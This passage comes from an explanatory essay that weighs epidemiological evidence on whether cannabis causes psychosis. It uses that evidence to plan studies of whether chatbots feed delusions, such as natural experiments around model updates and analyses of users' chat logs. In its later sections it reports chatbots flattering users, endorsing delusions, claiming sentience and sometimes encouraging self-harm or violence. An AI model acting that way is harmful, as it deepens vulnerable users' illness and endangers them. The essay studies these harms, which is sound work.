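Removing the influence of family background lowers the odds ratio by more than half, but it lowers the attributable fraction, the share of cases among cannabis abusers that the drug caused, by only about a sixth. If cannabis multiplies risk by four, it causes three-quarters of those cases, and if it multiplies risk by ten, it causes nine-tenths. The estimate falls by more than half only with the seven-year figure, which is probably too low. "Exaggerated" therefore seems right, but whether "substantially" is justified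 depends on how many patients had used cannabis during a prodrome.

### Polygenic scores

Researchers can estimate part of people's predisposition from their DNA instead of inferring it from their relatives. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants, each weighted by how strongly it is associated with the illness.

Austin-Zimmerman, Spinazzola and colleagues calculated genetic risk scores for schizophrenia in people from two studies (*The impact of schizophrenia genetic load and heavy cannabis use*, 2024). They scored 405 patients and 693 controls from EU-GEI, the European study in which Di Forti's group had found the highest odds of psychosis among daily users of strong cannabis. They also scored 143,600 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study, of whom 743 had a psychotic disorder.

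The score did measure a real risk. In the European sample, 57% of people in the highest fifth of scores were patients, compared with 21% in the lowest fifth. But it did not predict who used cannabis or how often. Daily users had 3.7 times the odds of psychosis, and adjusting for the score did not change that figure. For daily users of strong cannabis, the adjusted odds ratio was 5.09 (3.08 to 8.43).

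In UK Biobank, people without psychosis who had higher scores were slightly more likely to have used cannabis daily, with an odds ratio of 1.14 for each standard deviation. Most of this link disappeared when the researchers also adjusted for genetic liability to cannabis use disorder. Even the original link is too weak to matter much. Daily users' scores would be about 0.13 standard deviations higher than those of people who had never used cannabis, and in the European sample each standard deviation goes with roughly 1.77 times the odds of psychosis. If cannabis had no effect, the difference in scores would produce an odds ratio of:

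1.77^0.13 ≈ 1.08

This seems to contradict the Swedish study, in which family background explained most of the association. One reason is that the scores capture only part of the inherited risk. Johnson and colleagues report that common variants account for about 21% of the variation in liability to schizophrenia, whereas in twin studies genes account for about 80%. Even a perfect score based on common variants would miss about three-quarters of the inherited risk. Siblings also share an upbringing, which a polygenic score does not measure. In addition, errors in the registers may have made the Swedish sibling estimate too low. The polygenic results show that one measurable part of predisposition is not an important confounder, but the rest still could be.

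### Are only predisposed people harmed?

If cannabis harmed only people with a high genetic risk, its odds ratio should be much higher among people with high polygenic scores. Austin-Zimmerman and colleagues tested for this interaction and found no evidence of it in either sample. *Independent contribution of polygenic risk for schizophrenia and cannabis use* reports the same result for milder psychotic experiences in 1,740 young people from a European cohort and 1,223 from a Dutch one.

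These results count against the claim that people with low scores can use cannabis safely. Predisposition still matters, because the same increase in odds would produce far more additional cases among people already at high risk. If daily use multiplies everyone's odds by 3.7, a risk of 0.5% rises to about 1.8%, while a risk of 3% rises to about 10%.

A weaker version of the claim also remains possible, because a polygenic score is only a rough guide to predisposition. In the earlier example, heavy use raises a predisposed person's risk from 5.5% to 15.5% and leaves everyone else's at 0.5%. Suppose 30% of people with high scores are predisposed, compared with 10% of people with low scores.

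| | Risk without heavy use | Risk with heavy use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scores | 2.0% | 5.0% | 2.5 |
| Low scores | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2.0 |

In this example, the exposure harms only predisposed people, but the two ratios are so similar that a study of 405 patients could easily miss the difference.

*Further Evidence That Cannabis Moderates Familial Correlation of Psychosis-Related Experiences* (van Winkel, 2015) also provides some evidence of an interaction, from healthy siblings of people with psychosis. Among siblings whose urine tests showed recent cannabis use, mild psychotic traits correlated about three times as strongly with their relative's symptoms as among the other siblings. Cannabis may have brought out a hidden vulnerability. Because the test detects recent use, the effect could also have been temporary, like the reactions in the THC experiments.

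### Sibling comparisons for chatbots

Scandinavian registers identify siblings and record psychiatric diagnoses, but they contain no reliable record of chatbot use. Adding it to medical notes would not be enough, because a doctor would often note a patient's chatbot use only because the patient was already deluded. In the Swedish study, by contrast, the cannabis record came more than seven years before the diagnosis on average. Researchers would need to survey both siblings before either became deluded, or get their permission to link their chatbot accounts to the registers.

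To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled risk, a study would need about 70 pairs in which only one sibling was a heavy user and only one fell ill. At the Danish rate of 30 cases of schizophrenia and related disorders per 100,000 people per year, researchers would have to follow about 75,000 pairs with different levels of use for a year, or 7,500 pairs for ten years. The siblings should also be close in age. Giordano and colleagues accepted a difference of up to ten years, but siblings aged 15 and 25 when ChatGPT appeared were at very different stages of life.

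Comparing siblings would remove much of the confounding from inherited risk and shared upbringing, but it would not rule out reverse causation. If one sister starts talking to a chatbot all night because she is becoming manic, and the other stays well, the chatbot will seem to have made the first sister ill. Requiring a gap of several years between chatbot use and illness would not help, because the suspected effect is too fast, so a sibling study would need the same frequent measurements of symptoms and sleep as a cohort study. Loneliness would also remain a problem, because siblings who grew up together can have very different social lives.

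Measurement error could be worse for chatbots than for cannabis, because hours of use are a poor measure of dose and people may misremember them. A questionnaire study that found little difference between siblings would therefore be weak evidence that chatbots are safe. Account data would make the result much more informative, especially if researchers also scored the chatbot's replies.

### Genetic studies of chatbot use

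Polygenic scores offer a quicker way to investigate one of the main doubts, which is whether genetic predisposition could explain an association between chatbot use and psychosis. Researchers could ask several thousand people who have already given DNA how they use chatbots, and check whether those with a higher schizophrenia score use them more, without waiting for anyone to become psychotic. If the score were linked to chatbot use as weakly as it is to daily cannabis use in UK Biobank, the part of predisposition that these scores measure could not explain a large association between heavy chatbot use and psychosis. If the link were strong, any later study would have to adjust for the score.

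UK Biobank would be poorly suited to this. Its participants were at least 40 when they joined between 2006 and 2010, so they are now in their mid-fifties or older, well past the age at which psychosis usually begins. Their chatbot habits may also differ a lot from those of 20-year-olds. A cohort of teenagers or young adults would be more useful. If enough of them later developed psychosis, researchers could test whether heavy chatbot use was more dangerous for those with high scores. But finding no interaction would not prove that chatbots can harm people with no predisposition.

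Mendelian randomisation is much less promising as a test of whether chatbots cause delusions. For alcohol, researchers can use a gene that affects how the body breaks down alcohol and makes drinking unpleasant for some people. Chatbot use has no obvious genetic counterpart. A variant linked to heavy chatbot use would probably act through education, loneliness, curiosity or poor sleep, and several of these could affect the risk of psychosis independently of chatbot use. That would violate the method's third assumption, that the variant affects psychosis only through chatbot use.

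Such a variant might not stay useful for long either. Austin-Zimmerman and colleagues cite a twin study in which the genetic correlation for frequency of cannabis use was lower where the drug was legal, which suggests that social conditions affect how much genes influence use. People's reasons for using chatbots are changing much faster than cannabis laws. Genes that predicted heavy chatbot use in 2023, when such use may mostly have reflected an interest in technology, might not predict it now that more than a billion people use AI.

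## Natural experiments, from legalisation to model updates

A natural experiment is a change in exposure caused by an outside event, such as a law or a product update, rather than by the people exposed. Thapar and Rutter (2019), in *Do natural experiments have an important future*, explain that such events can separate an exposure from the things that usually go with it. For example, early symptoms or an inherited risk may lead a teenager to take up cannabis, but a teenager's early symptoms don't cause a country to legalise it.

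### Where are the extra cases?

Cannabis use has grown greatly since the 1960s. If the drug causes schizophrenia, schizophrenia should have become more common too, as long as its other causes stayed the same. *Can we interrogate public databases to fill critical gaps* suggests that this expectation may have dominated the cannabis debate more than all the other evidence combined.

Cannabis use in England and Wales rose tenfold between 1970 and 2002, and eighteenfold among people under 18. *Cannabis and schizophrenia* (2007) forecast that, if cannabis was a cause of schizophrenia, the rate of new cases among men there would rise by 29% between 1990 and 2010. Cannabis would then account for about a quarter of new cases if light use was also harmful, or a tenth if only heavy use was harmful and doubled the risk.

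*Assessing the impact of cannabis* (Frisher, Crome and colleagues, 2009) checked part of this forecast against the records of 183 British general practices, which covered almost 600,000 patients a year aged 16 to 44. It found no increase in schizophrenia or psychosis between 1996 and 2005. In Zurich, by contrast, first admissions for psychosis rose among young people after cannabis became easier to get, according to an extract in Drug Policy Facts' *Cannabis Use and Diagnoses of Schizophrenia and Psychoses*. In South London, new cases of schizophrenia doubled between the 1960s and the 1990s. But a city's population and its doctors' diagnostic habits also change over thirty years, so without more detail, neither a rise nor a flat rate is strong evidence about whether cannabis causes psychosis.

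### Ontario

The most detailed test comes from Canada. The country expanded medical cannabis in 2014, announced at the end of 2015 that it would legalise recreational use, and did so in October 2018. In *Changes in Incident Schizophrenia Diagnoses Associated With Cannabis Use Disorder*, Myran, Pugliese and colleagues (2025) used the health records of 13.6 million people in Ontario aged 14 to 65. They counted someone as having cannabis use disorder if that person had been to an emergency department or stayed in hospital because of cannabis in the previous three years.

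| | 2006 to Nov 2015 | Dec 2015 to Sept 2018 | Oct 2018 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New schizophrenia patients with cannabis use disorder | 7.0% | 11.8% | 16.7% |
| Adjusted hazard ratio for schizophrenia | 2.60 | 2.83 | 3.07 |
| Attributable fraction | 3.7% | 7.3% | 10.3% |
| New schizophrenia cases per 100,000 people per year | 53.5 | 52.8 | 53.3 |
| New cases of unspecified psychosis per 100,000 people per year | 33.9 | 45.8 | 54.3 |

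The attributable fraction almost tripled while the schizophrenia rate hardly changed. Comparing single years, the schizophrenia rate fell from 69.3 per 100,000 in 2006 to 54.5 in 2022, while the rate of unspecified psychosis rose from 30.0 to 55.1. The fall in schizophrenia must have come early, because the average for the whole first period was already 53.5.

Putting the last period's figures into the formula for the attributable fraction gives:

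0.167 × (3.07 − 1) / 3.07 ≈ 11.3%

The published figure is 10.3%. Myran and colleagues estimated a separate hazard ratio for each year. This calculation uses a single average, which gives a slightly higher answer. For example, hazard ratios of 2 and 4 correspond to 50% and 75% of exposed cases, or 62.5% on average, but the average hazard ratio of 3 corresponds to 67%. The averaging may not explain the whole gap.

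The formula assumes that the hazard ratio reflects causation, so neither figure shows that cannabis caused a tenth of the cases. Suppose cannabis has no effect on schizophrenia, but people who will develop schizophrenia are about three times as likely as others to end up in hospital because of cannabis. At first, 6% of them do, compared with 2% of everyone else. Cannabis use then triples throughout the population, so the shares become 18% and 6%. The formula would put the attributable fraction at 4% before the change and 12% after it, much like Ontario's figures, even though the number of people with schizophrenia had not changed.

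They are also close to what a real effect would produce. If the published fractions were causal, other causes accounted for 96.3% of cases in the first period, or 51.5 per 100,000. Had those causes stayed constant, the total in the last period would have been:

51.5 / (1 − 0.103) ≈ 57.4

That is only 7% above the first period's rate. A small decline in some other cause, or a slight change in how doctors diagnose schizophrenia, could have hidden a rise that small.

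Myran and colleagues think diagnostic practice probably changed. Doctors may have become less willing to diagnose schizophrenia in people who use drugs, and recorded an unspecified psychosis instead. Together, the two diagnoses rose 23% between the first and last periods, although this counts some people twice. The causal explanation predicts a larger rise than the one in schizophrenia alone, but only about a third of the rise in the two diagnoses combined.

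The same calculation for separate age groups shows that something other than cannabis was affecting the rates:

| Group | Expected change in schizophrenia rate if the fractions are causal | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Males 14–18 | +5% | −19% |
| Males 19–24 | +13% | +4% |
| Males 25–44 | +8% | +17% |
| Females 14–18 | +2% | +22% |
| Females 19–24 | +8% | +31% |
| Females 25–44 | +5% | −11% |

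Men aged 19 to 24 were expected to have the largest increase but had almost none. The largest increases were among girls and young women, and cannabis could explain only a small part of those increases even if it had caused every case attributed to it.

The exposure measure also has problems. In Smithsonian magazine's *Inside the Quest to Understand the Link Between Cannabis and Schizophrenia*, Peter Grinspoon, a cannabis specialist at Massachusetts General Hospital, objects that it includes people who took too large a dose only once. It also misses most people who have trouble cutting down, since few of them go to hospital. If hospitals became better at recording cannabis problems, the attributable fraction would rise without any change in use.

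A follow-up by Myran's group covered 12.2 million people born in Ontario between 1960 and 2009 (HealthDay's *Incidence of psychotic disorders higher in more recent birth cohorts*, 2026). From 1997 to 2023, new psychotic disorders rose by 60% among people aged 14 to 20, and were stable or fell among those aged 21 to 50. According to the University of Ottawa, people born in the early 1990s were 74% more likely to have a diagnosis by age 20 than people born in the late 1970s, but only 37.5% more likely by age 30. The gap would narrow in this way if cannabis, or something else, only made some illnesses start earlier, or if illnesses were detected earlier.

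### Denmark

Denmark's attributable fraction also rose, from about 2% to as much as 8%. *Development Over Time of the Population-Attributable Risk Fraction for Cannabis Use Disorder* (2021) reports that the hazard ratio stayed at around 4 for most of the time from 1972 to 2016, so the fraction rose mainly because more patients had a cannabis diagnosis. Carsten Hjorthøj, who worked on the study, told The Hospitalist that the numbers were exactly what one would expect if cannabis were a cause. A constant confounder combined with rising cannabis use would also have produced them.

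*Association between cannabis use disorder and schizophrenia stronger in young males* (Hjorthøj, Compton and colleagues, 2023) extended the analysis to 2021 and separated the sexes. The fraction of schizophrenia cases attributable to cannabis use disorder reached 15% among men and about 4% among women. The hazard ratio for both sexes together fell from 30.2 to 2.3 after adjustment, mostly because the researchers adjusted for other psychiatric diagnoses. They suspect this removed too much of the association, since some of those diagnoses may have been steps between cannabis use and schizophrenia.

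They also argue that genes are unlikely to explain why the fraction rose faster among men, since a population's genes barely change in fifty years. But the fraction could grow without any genetic change if cannabis use rose among all men, including those at high genetic risk. A better argument is that the hazard ratio among men rose from about 2 to about 3, while the THC content of Danish cannabis more than doubled between 2006 and 2016. That fits stronger cannabis doing more harm, although the kind of man who receives a cannabis diagnosis may also have changed.

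### Studies of legalisation that found nothing

If legalisation quickly made more people psychotic, the rate of psychosis should have risen when the law took effect. *Associations Between Canada's Cannabis Legalization and Emergency Department Presentations* (Callaghan, Sanches and colleagues, 2022) looked for a change in weekly emergency visits in Ontario and Alberta. Visits for cannabis-induced psychosis doubled between 2015 and 2019, but they were already rising before legalisation in October 2018 and did not jump afterwards. Visits for schizophrenia and related disorders rose by an estimated 24 a week, with a confidence interval from 18 fewer to 67 more. There were about 850 such visits a week, so the result is compatible with anything from a 2% fall to an 8% rise.

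It was also a weak test of cannabis, because the law hardly changed heavy use at first. Daily or almost daily use went from 7.2% to 7.1% in Alberta and from 6.4% to 6.0% in Ontario. Legal products were scarce and relatively expensive, and Ontario had no physical shops for the first few months. Myran and colleagues found that the attributable fraction for schizophrenia had been growing steadily for years and did not grow faster after legalisation. For unspecified psychosis, growth sped up after the 2015 liberalisation but not after the 2018 law.

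Part of the difficulty is that legalisation happens gradually, according to a commentary by Jodi Gilman cited in The Mental Elf's *Cannabis legalisation*. People often start to accept and use cannabis more before the law changes, while a full commercial market takes years to develop. Ontario lifted its restrictions on shops and began selling stronger products in early 2020, just as the pandemic disrupted hospital care. Emergency visits for cannabis-induced psychosis then rose by about 40%, according to *Cannabis, psychosis, and violence*, but it is hard to separate the effects of the market changes from those of the pandemic.

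The results are also weak because different outcomes respond at different speeds. A 23-year Danish study, *Changes in cannabis potency and cannabis-related psychiatric harms*, found that the THC content of seized cannabis was most closely linked to cannabis-induced psychosis in the same year. This link appeared only after the researchers adjusted for psychoses induced by other drugs. Changes in schizophrenia rates would take longer to appear, since people have to start using cannabis, fall ill, see a doctor and get a diagnosis.

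*State Cannabis Legalization and Psychosis-Related Health Care Utilization* (Elser, Humphreys and colleagues, 2023) compared US states using insurance claims from 63.7 million people between 2003 and 2017. It concluded that the findings did not support an association between legalisation and psychosis-related diagnoses. But the rate of these diagnoses in states with legal recreational shops was 1.39 times the rate in states without any cannabis law (confidence interval 0.98 to 1.97). That interval runs from almost no difference to nearly double, so the study could easily have missed a large effect.

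The 1.39 estimate may also be too high. As a check, Elser and colleagues looked at laws that make naloxone, an antidote to opioid overdoses, easier to get. These laws should not affect psychosis, but they were associated with 18% more psychosis diagnoses. States that relax their drug laws therefore seem to differ from others in some way that the analysis did not capture. The claims data also mixed new illness with continuing treatment, so a rise could come from existing patients seeing doctors more often.

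### Should chatbots have filled the hospitals by now?

Nielsen and Osler's objection that there are too few cases is a version of the population argument. Torous told the Harvard Gazette that psychiatrists are not seeing people come to hospital saying AI caused their illness. This is weak evidence, because people with a delusion usually don't think they have one, let alone that a chatbot caused it. But a large rise in the total number of psychosis cases should be visible whatever the patients say.

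How large a rise should one expect? Suppose 10% of adults are heavy chatbot users and heavy use multiplies their risk of psychosis by 1.5. Compared with a world without the effect, the rate of new cases would be:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.05

It would rise by only 5%. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Share of adults who are heavy users | Risk 1.5 times normal | Risk 2 times normal | Risk 5 times normal |
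|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.5% | +1% | +4% |
| 10% | +5% | +10% | +40% |

If the rate of first psychoses rose by 5%, a hospital that normally sees 100 a year would see 105, but its yearly total can easily vary by 20 up or down by chance. Ontario has about 5,000 new schizophrenia diagnoses a year, so a 5% rise would add 250. A total that size usually varies by no more than 140 by chance, so the increase might be noticeable if nothing else changed. But unspecified psychosis in Ontario rose by 60% between the first and last policy periods, for reasons still unclear, so an extra 5% would be very hard to pick out.

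The absence of a visible wave of cases is evidence against the scenario in the bottom right-hand corner of the table, since it is implausible that 10% of adults have five times the normal risk without anyone noticing. It is very weak evidence against a risk of 1.5 times normal, which would still be serious for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

An informal survey suggests that even the cases people know about would barely change the total number of psychosis diagnoses. *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked 4,156 readers whether anyone close to them had shown signs of "AI psychosis". They reported 77 cases. Assuming that each reader had about 150 family members, colleagues and close friends, that is one case per 8,000 people, which the post rounds to 1 in 10,000 a year. Only about a tenth of the cases involved people with no known risk factors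 who became fully psychotic, or about 1 in 100,000 a year. Ontario has about 108 new diagnoses of schizophrenia or unspecified psychosis per 100,000 people per year, so these cases would add about 1% even if chatbots had caused all of them.

The readers were not typical of the general population, and they may not have known about their friends' earlier symptoms. However, the same method gave roughly the right answer when the author asked readers how many people they knew named Michael or with an identical twin. The result is useful as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

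Population rates can also make chatbots look responsible for a rise they didn't cause. Psychotic disorders among Ontario's teenagers had been rising for two decades before ChatGPT existed, so a higher rate in 2027 than in 2022 would not by itself be evidence that chatbots contributed.

### The GPT-4o update and other sudden changes

Researchers can learn more from an abrupt change than from a gradual increase in use. The best-known abrupt change for chatbots was OpenAI's release, on 25 April 2025, of a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon posted examples of the model praising absurd business plans and congratulating people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. It later said that it had used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a new way during training, and that this had weakened the signal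 that limited sycophancy.

The update reached an enormous number of people, and none of them received it because they were becoming ill. But it lasted only about four days, and many of the known delusions took weeks to develop. Ontario would normally have about 55 new schizophrenia diagnoses in four days. If 10% of people were heavy users and the update doubled their risk for those four days, there would be five or six more, well within chance variation. The versions of GPT-4o before and after the update were also sycophantic, so the contrast was smaller than the publicity made it seem. The update alone can't explain the cluster of Human Line Project reports, because most of those six months came after the rollback.

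Other changes lasted longer or affected a more clearly defined group.

| Event | Who was affected | What else changed | Outcome to link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update, 25–28 April 2025 | ChatGPT users worldwide | Broader memory two weeks earlier; heavy publicity | Daily emergency visits for mania or psychosis |
| ChatGPT starts drawing on all past conversations, 10 April 2025 | Paying users outside most of Europe; free users from 3 June | GPT-4o update during the same weeks | Psychiatric visits among subscribers, by country |
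| GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o, 7 August 2025 | All users at first; paying users could return to GPT-4o within days | OpenAI soon made GPT-5 warmer; publicity about delusions | New or worsening psychosis in free and paying users |
| OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT, 13 February 2026 | The few users who still chose it | Distress over losing it; moves to other chatbots | Symptoms and sleep in former GPT-4o users |
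| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s, 25 November 2025 | Teenagers using its companion characters | Shrinking daily time limits in the weeks before | Emergency visits just below and above age 18 |
| Italy's block on ChatGPT, 31 March to 28 April 2023 | Users in Italy | Some people got round it with a VPN | Italian admissions compared with Spanish or French ones |
| ChatGPT outage, 10 June 2025 | Users worldwide, for over ten hours | Some people switched to rival chatbots | Sleep-tracker data and calls to crisis lines |

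The removal of GPT-4o could help test whether chatbots cause delusions because it took away a model with a poor record on them, but too few people still used it for national statistics to show a change. OpenAI said that by then only 0.1% of users chose it each day. If that was about 800,000 people and they fell ill at the Danish rate of 30 per 100,000 per year, only 20 would develop schizophrenia or a related disorder in an average month. Those who had stayed with the old model were also probably unusually attached to it. Nielsen and Osler mention users who grieve when an update "kills" a companion, so symptoms might get worse straight after a removal even if the model had been doing harm.

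Character.AI's age limit offers a neater comparison. Someone aged 17 years and 11 months lost access to open-ended conversations, while someone two months older kept it. The two are otherwise much alike, and the risk of psychosis does not jump at 18. Many patients do move from child to adult services at that age, so researchers would have to check whether the change in care affected the results. Some teenagers probably lied about their age or went to another chatbot, which would make any effect look smaller.

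Italy's block lasted longer than the GPT-4o update but came only four months after ChatGPT's launch, when few people's daily routines depended on it. Finding no effect in 2023 would be weak evidence about the more personal and persistent chatbots of 2025. An outage is more useful for studying sleep than psychosis. If heavy users slept longer when ChatGPT was down, that would support one proposed route from chatbot use to illness.

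### An interrupted time series, step by step

An interrupted time series tests whether a trend changes when an event happens. Callaghan and colleagues used one for legalisation, with 185 weeks of data before the law and 63 after it. A study of GPT-5's arrival in August 2025 could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the outcome, the date and the expected delay before looking at the results. Weekly emergency visits for mania or psychosis would suit chatbots better than schizophrenia diagnoses, which can take months.
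2. Check that the event changed the exposure. In Canada, legalisation barely changed daily cannabis use. Here, researchers would need to know how many people stopped using GPT-4o, and whether GPT-5 really endorsed fewer delusions.
3. Use several years of earlier data to estimate the trend and the seasonal pattern, then project them past the event.
4. Compare the projection with what happened. Look for both an immediate jump and a change in slope.
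5. Repeat the analysis with an outcome that the event should not affect. Callaghan and colleagues used psychoses caused by alcohol and amphetamines. For chatbots, psychosis among people over 75 might serve, as few of them are likely to be heavy users.
6. Repeat it with false dates. If a random week in 2024 also appears to have an effect, the model is probably unreliable.

Leaving out the seasonal pattern, the model is:

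visits = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × *D* + *d* × *D* × (*t* − *T*)

Here *t* is the week, *T* is the week of the event, and *D* is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. *b* is the earlier trend, *c* is the immediate jump, and *d* is the change in slope. If GPT-4o had been making people psychotic and GPT-5 was safer, *c* or *d* should be negative.

Suppose the projection is 210 visits a week and the actual number is 200, or about 5% lower. If visits by people over 75 are also 3% below their projection, something general, such as a warm summer or a change in hospital policy, probably explains most of the fall. The chatbot could then explain only about 2 percentage points of it.

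A study would need about 6,400 cases before the event and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% change. Ontario would take about eight months to record that many first diagnoses of schizophrenia or unspecified psychosis. To have the same chance of detecting a 1% change, the study would need almost 160,000 cases in each period. Ontario would take more than fifteen years to record that many, and several generations of chatbots would be replaced in that time.

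Counting only patients whose notes mention a chatbot would be a mistake. It would make the outcome more specific, but growing awareness among doctors would distort the count, as it may have done with the timing of the Vanderbilt cases. A count of all psychosis cases hides small effects, but publicity about AI is less likely to distort it.

The speed of the suspected effect makes cohort studies harder but helps natural experiments, because a real change should appear soon after the event. The longer the delay, the more other changes could explain the result.

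### Comparing places before everyone has the product

A staggered release reaches some people before others, so those still waiting can serve as a comparison group. Elser and colleagues used the same idea to study cannabis laws, which American states adopted in different years. Researchers might be able to study ChatGPT's broader memory this way, because OpenAI first gave it to paying users outside most of Europe.

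In an invented example, emergency visits for psychosis rise from 400 to 440 a month, or 10%, in a country that has just received the feature. In a country that does not have it yet, they rise from 300 to 318, or 6%. Dividing 1.10 by 1.06 gives 1.04, so the feature may have raised visits by about 4%. This comparison cancels out any steady difference between the countries, such as the number of psychiatrists, and any change that affects both equally.

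To carry out such a study, researchers would:

1. Establish exactly when each place, and each type of account, received the feature.
2. Check that psychosis rates in the places were moving in parallel beforehand. If they were already diverging, the later difference means little.
3. Compare each place that has received the feature only with places that have not. Once the second country gets it, the first is no longer a good comparison, because the effect there may still be building up. Elser and colleagues checked their results with a statistical method that allows for effects that change over time.
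4. Test a change that should have no effect, as Elser and colleagues did with naloxone laws. A new image tool released in the same places at the same time might be suitable.

Comparing whole countries would probably not reveal the memory feature's effect. If 5% of adults were paying subscribers and the feature raised their risk by half, the national rate would rise by only 2.5%. Detecting that rise would take more than 25,000 cases in each period. Free users also received a version of the feature less than two months after subscribers did, and the GPT-4o update came out in between. That update reached Europe too, so its effect would cancel out only if sycophancy did the same harm with and without the broader memory.

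Comparing subscribers directly would avoid most of the dilution. Researchers would need data on when each account received the feature and whether its owner left it on, and would need to link these, with permission, to medical records. Their main analysis should compare everyone offered the feature, including those who turned it off, with everyone still waiting for it, because people who choose to keep a chatbot's memory on may already differ from those who don't. Only the company knows when the feature reached each user, since public announcements give just the date the release began.

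## Chat logs and company data

Chatbot companies also hold dated logs of conversations, like those that made some of the case reports informative. Cannabis cohorts had no comparable record. The Swedish conscripts, for example, answered questions about drugs only once. If someone became deluded over three weeks, a log may show who first raised the odd idea and how the chatbot answered.

Message times also give some information about sleep. If the longest gap between a person's messages in a day is three hours, that person can't have slept longer than that at a stretch. A long gap is less informative, since the person may have been awake doing something else. Logs also leave out drug use, missed medication and arguments at home, and they can be incomplete if the person deleted conversations or used a second chatbot.

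### The conversations of 19 people

The first detailed study of such logs was *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, led by Jared Moore of Stanford University. Moore's group collected conversations from people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them. Some people uploaded their logs through a survey, others came through the Human Line Project, and journalists referred the rest. The researchers dropped logs that were not in English, were hard to process or showed no sign of delusions, which left 391,562 messages from 19 people. OpenAI supported the work with a gift and free use of its models, but the users supplied the logs.

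The researchers read samples of the logs and listed 28 behaviours to look for, such as a chatbot claiming to be conscious. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then processed every message, along with the three before it, and scored from 0 to 10 how well the message matched each behaviour. A high enough score counted as a match. The researchers also labelled 560 messages themselves, and the model's labels agreed with their majority view 78% of the time. The model was less reliable on some rare behaviours. For example, it flagged 133 user messages as expressing violent thoughts, but two researchers who read them all confirmed only 82.

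The chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of its messages and presented itself as sentient in 21.2%. All 19 users treated it as sentient at some point. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56% of these messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after about 10%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged the user in a third of cases, although one passage of the paper gives 17%.

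Conversations continued for more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. A chatbot's declarations of love may keep people talking. But people already attached to a chatbot probably both talk about love and stay longer, so the same pattern could appear even if the declarations had no effect.

None of these percentages comes with a comparison figure for other users. If GPT-4o, the most common model in the logs, called people's ideas momentous in a third of its replies to everybody, the 37.5% figure would be weak evidence about delusions. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) quotes Moore as saying that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" the spirals. The logs support the claim that chatbots play a role better than the claim that they encourage the spirals.

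### Who influences whom

Ashish Mehta and several of the same researchers then used the logs to test whether the chatbots influenced the users or merely echoed them. *The Dynamics of Delusion* reports that chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3% of theirs. An AI model again labelled the messages. If its error rates were the same across all the messages as in the researchers' checks, the true shares are about 26% and 13%. The gap doesn't show who influenced whom, because chatbots usually write longer messages than users, which gives them more room to endorse a delusion.

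Their statistical model treats each endorsement as a push that makes later endorsements more likely and fades with every turn. For a user's message, it has this form:

log-odds = *a* + *b* × *C* + *d* × *U*

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds that the message endorses a delusion. *C* and *U* are running totals of earlier endorsements by the chatbot and the user, in which older ones count for less. A matching equation describes the chatbot's messages. For a typical participant, the published estimates imply that a single endorsement multiplies the odds of later ones as follows:

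| Who endorsed a delusion | Whose later messages | Next message | Third message | Fifth message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Chatbot's | 3.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Chatbot | User's | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| User | User's own | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot's own | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

For example, a user would endorse a delusion in about 4.8% of messages if neither they nor the chatbot had recently endorsed one. This rises to 7.9% straight after one endorsement by the chatbot.

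Users' messages had a strong but brief effect on what the chatbot wrote. The chatbot's most persistent effect was on its own later messages, which Mehta and colleagues compare to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going. This complicates the usual explanation, sycophancy. A chatbot that only agreed with the user would stop expressing the delusion when the user did, but these chatbots tended to stay consistent with what they had already written.

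To find out whether the model needed the chatbot's influence on the user at all, the researchers fitted it again without that part. A likelihood-ratio test compares how probable each version makes the observed labels. The fuller version can always fit at least as well, so the test asks whether it fits better than luck would explain. The statistic is twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

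2 × (130,192.91 − 128,698.67) ≈ 2,988

The fuller version has three extra parameters. If they were useless, the statistic would average about 3 and would exceed 16 only about once in a thousand tries, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

The number is so large partly because there were 180,921 user messages. The chatbot's influence raised the probability that the model gave to the correct label by an average factor of only about 1.008 per message. The model also resets at the start of each conversation, so it cannot detect an influence that builds up over days. It describes only what people type within a conversation, so it cannot show whether a belief persists afterward, as a delusion does.

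### Prediction without influence

The test shows that the chatbot's replies help predict what the user writes next, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages. Economists call this Granger causality. Mehta and colleagues point out that this does not prove causation, because something unmeasured may influence both the chatbot's replies and the user's messages.

Lost sleep could do this. Suppose a user sends as many messages on rested nights as on sleepless ones, and the chatbot has no influence on the user. On sleepless nights, 40% of the user's messages endorse a delusion, and 60% of the replies do, because the chatbot responds to hints in the writing that a yes-or-no label misses. On rested nights, the shares are 2% and 5%.

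Now take only the moments when the user's last message did not endorse the delusion:

| The chatbot's reply | Chance that it is a sleepless night | Chance that the user's next message endorses the delusion |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses the delusion | 88% | 35% |
| Does not | 20% | 10% |

The chatbot's reply predicts the user's next message very well, but only because it helps reveal what kind of night it is. A model in which the user and the chatbot influence each other would be wrong, even though it would fit this user much better than a model without the chatbot's influence.

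The labelling could have a similar effect. The AI that labelled a user's message also saw the reply before it, so it probably counted ambiguous messages, such as "what do we do next?", as endorsements more often when the reply was delusional.

The participants came through a support group for people harmed by chatbots. Someone whom a chatbot had talked out of an odd idea would have no reason to join, so the logs cannot show how often that happens. The model also left out the chatbot's corrections and refusals. The reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed came through the same group, so the studies may describe some of the same people and should not count as fully independent evidence.

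### Comparison logs and chance replies

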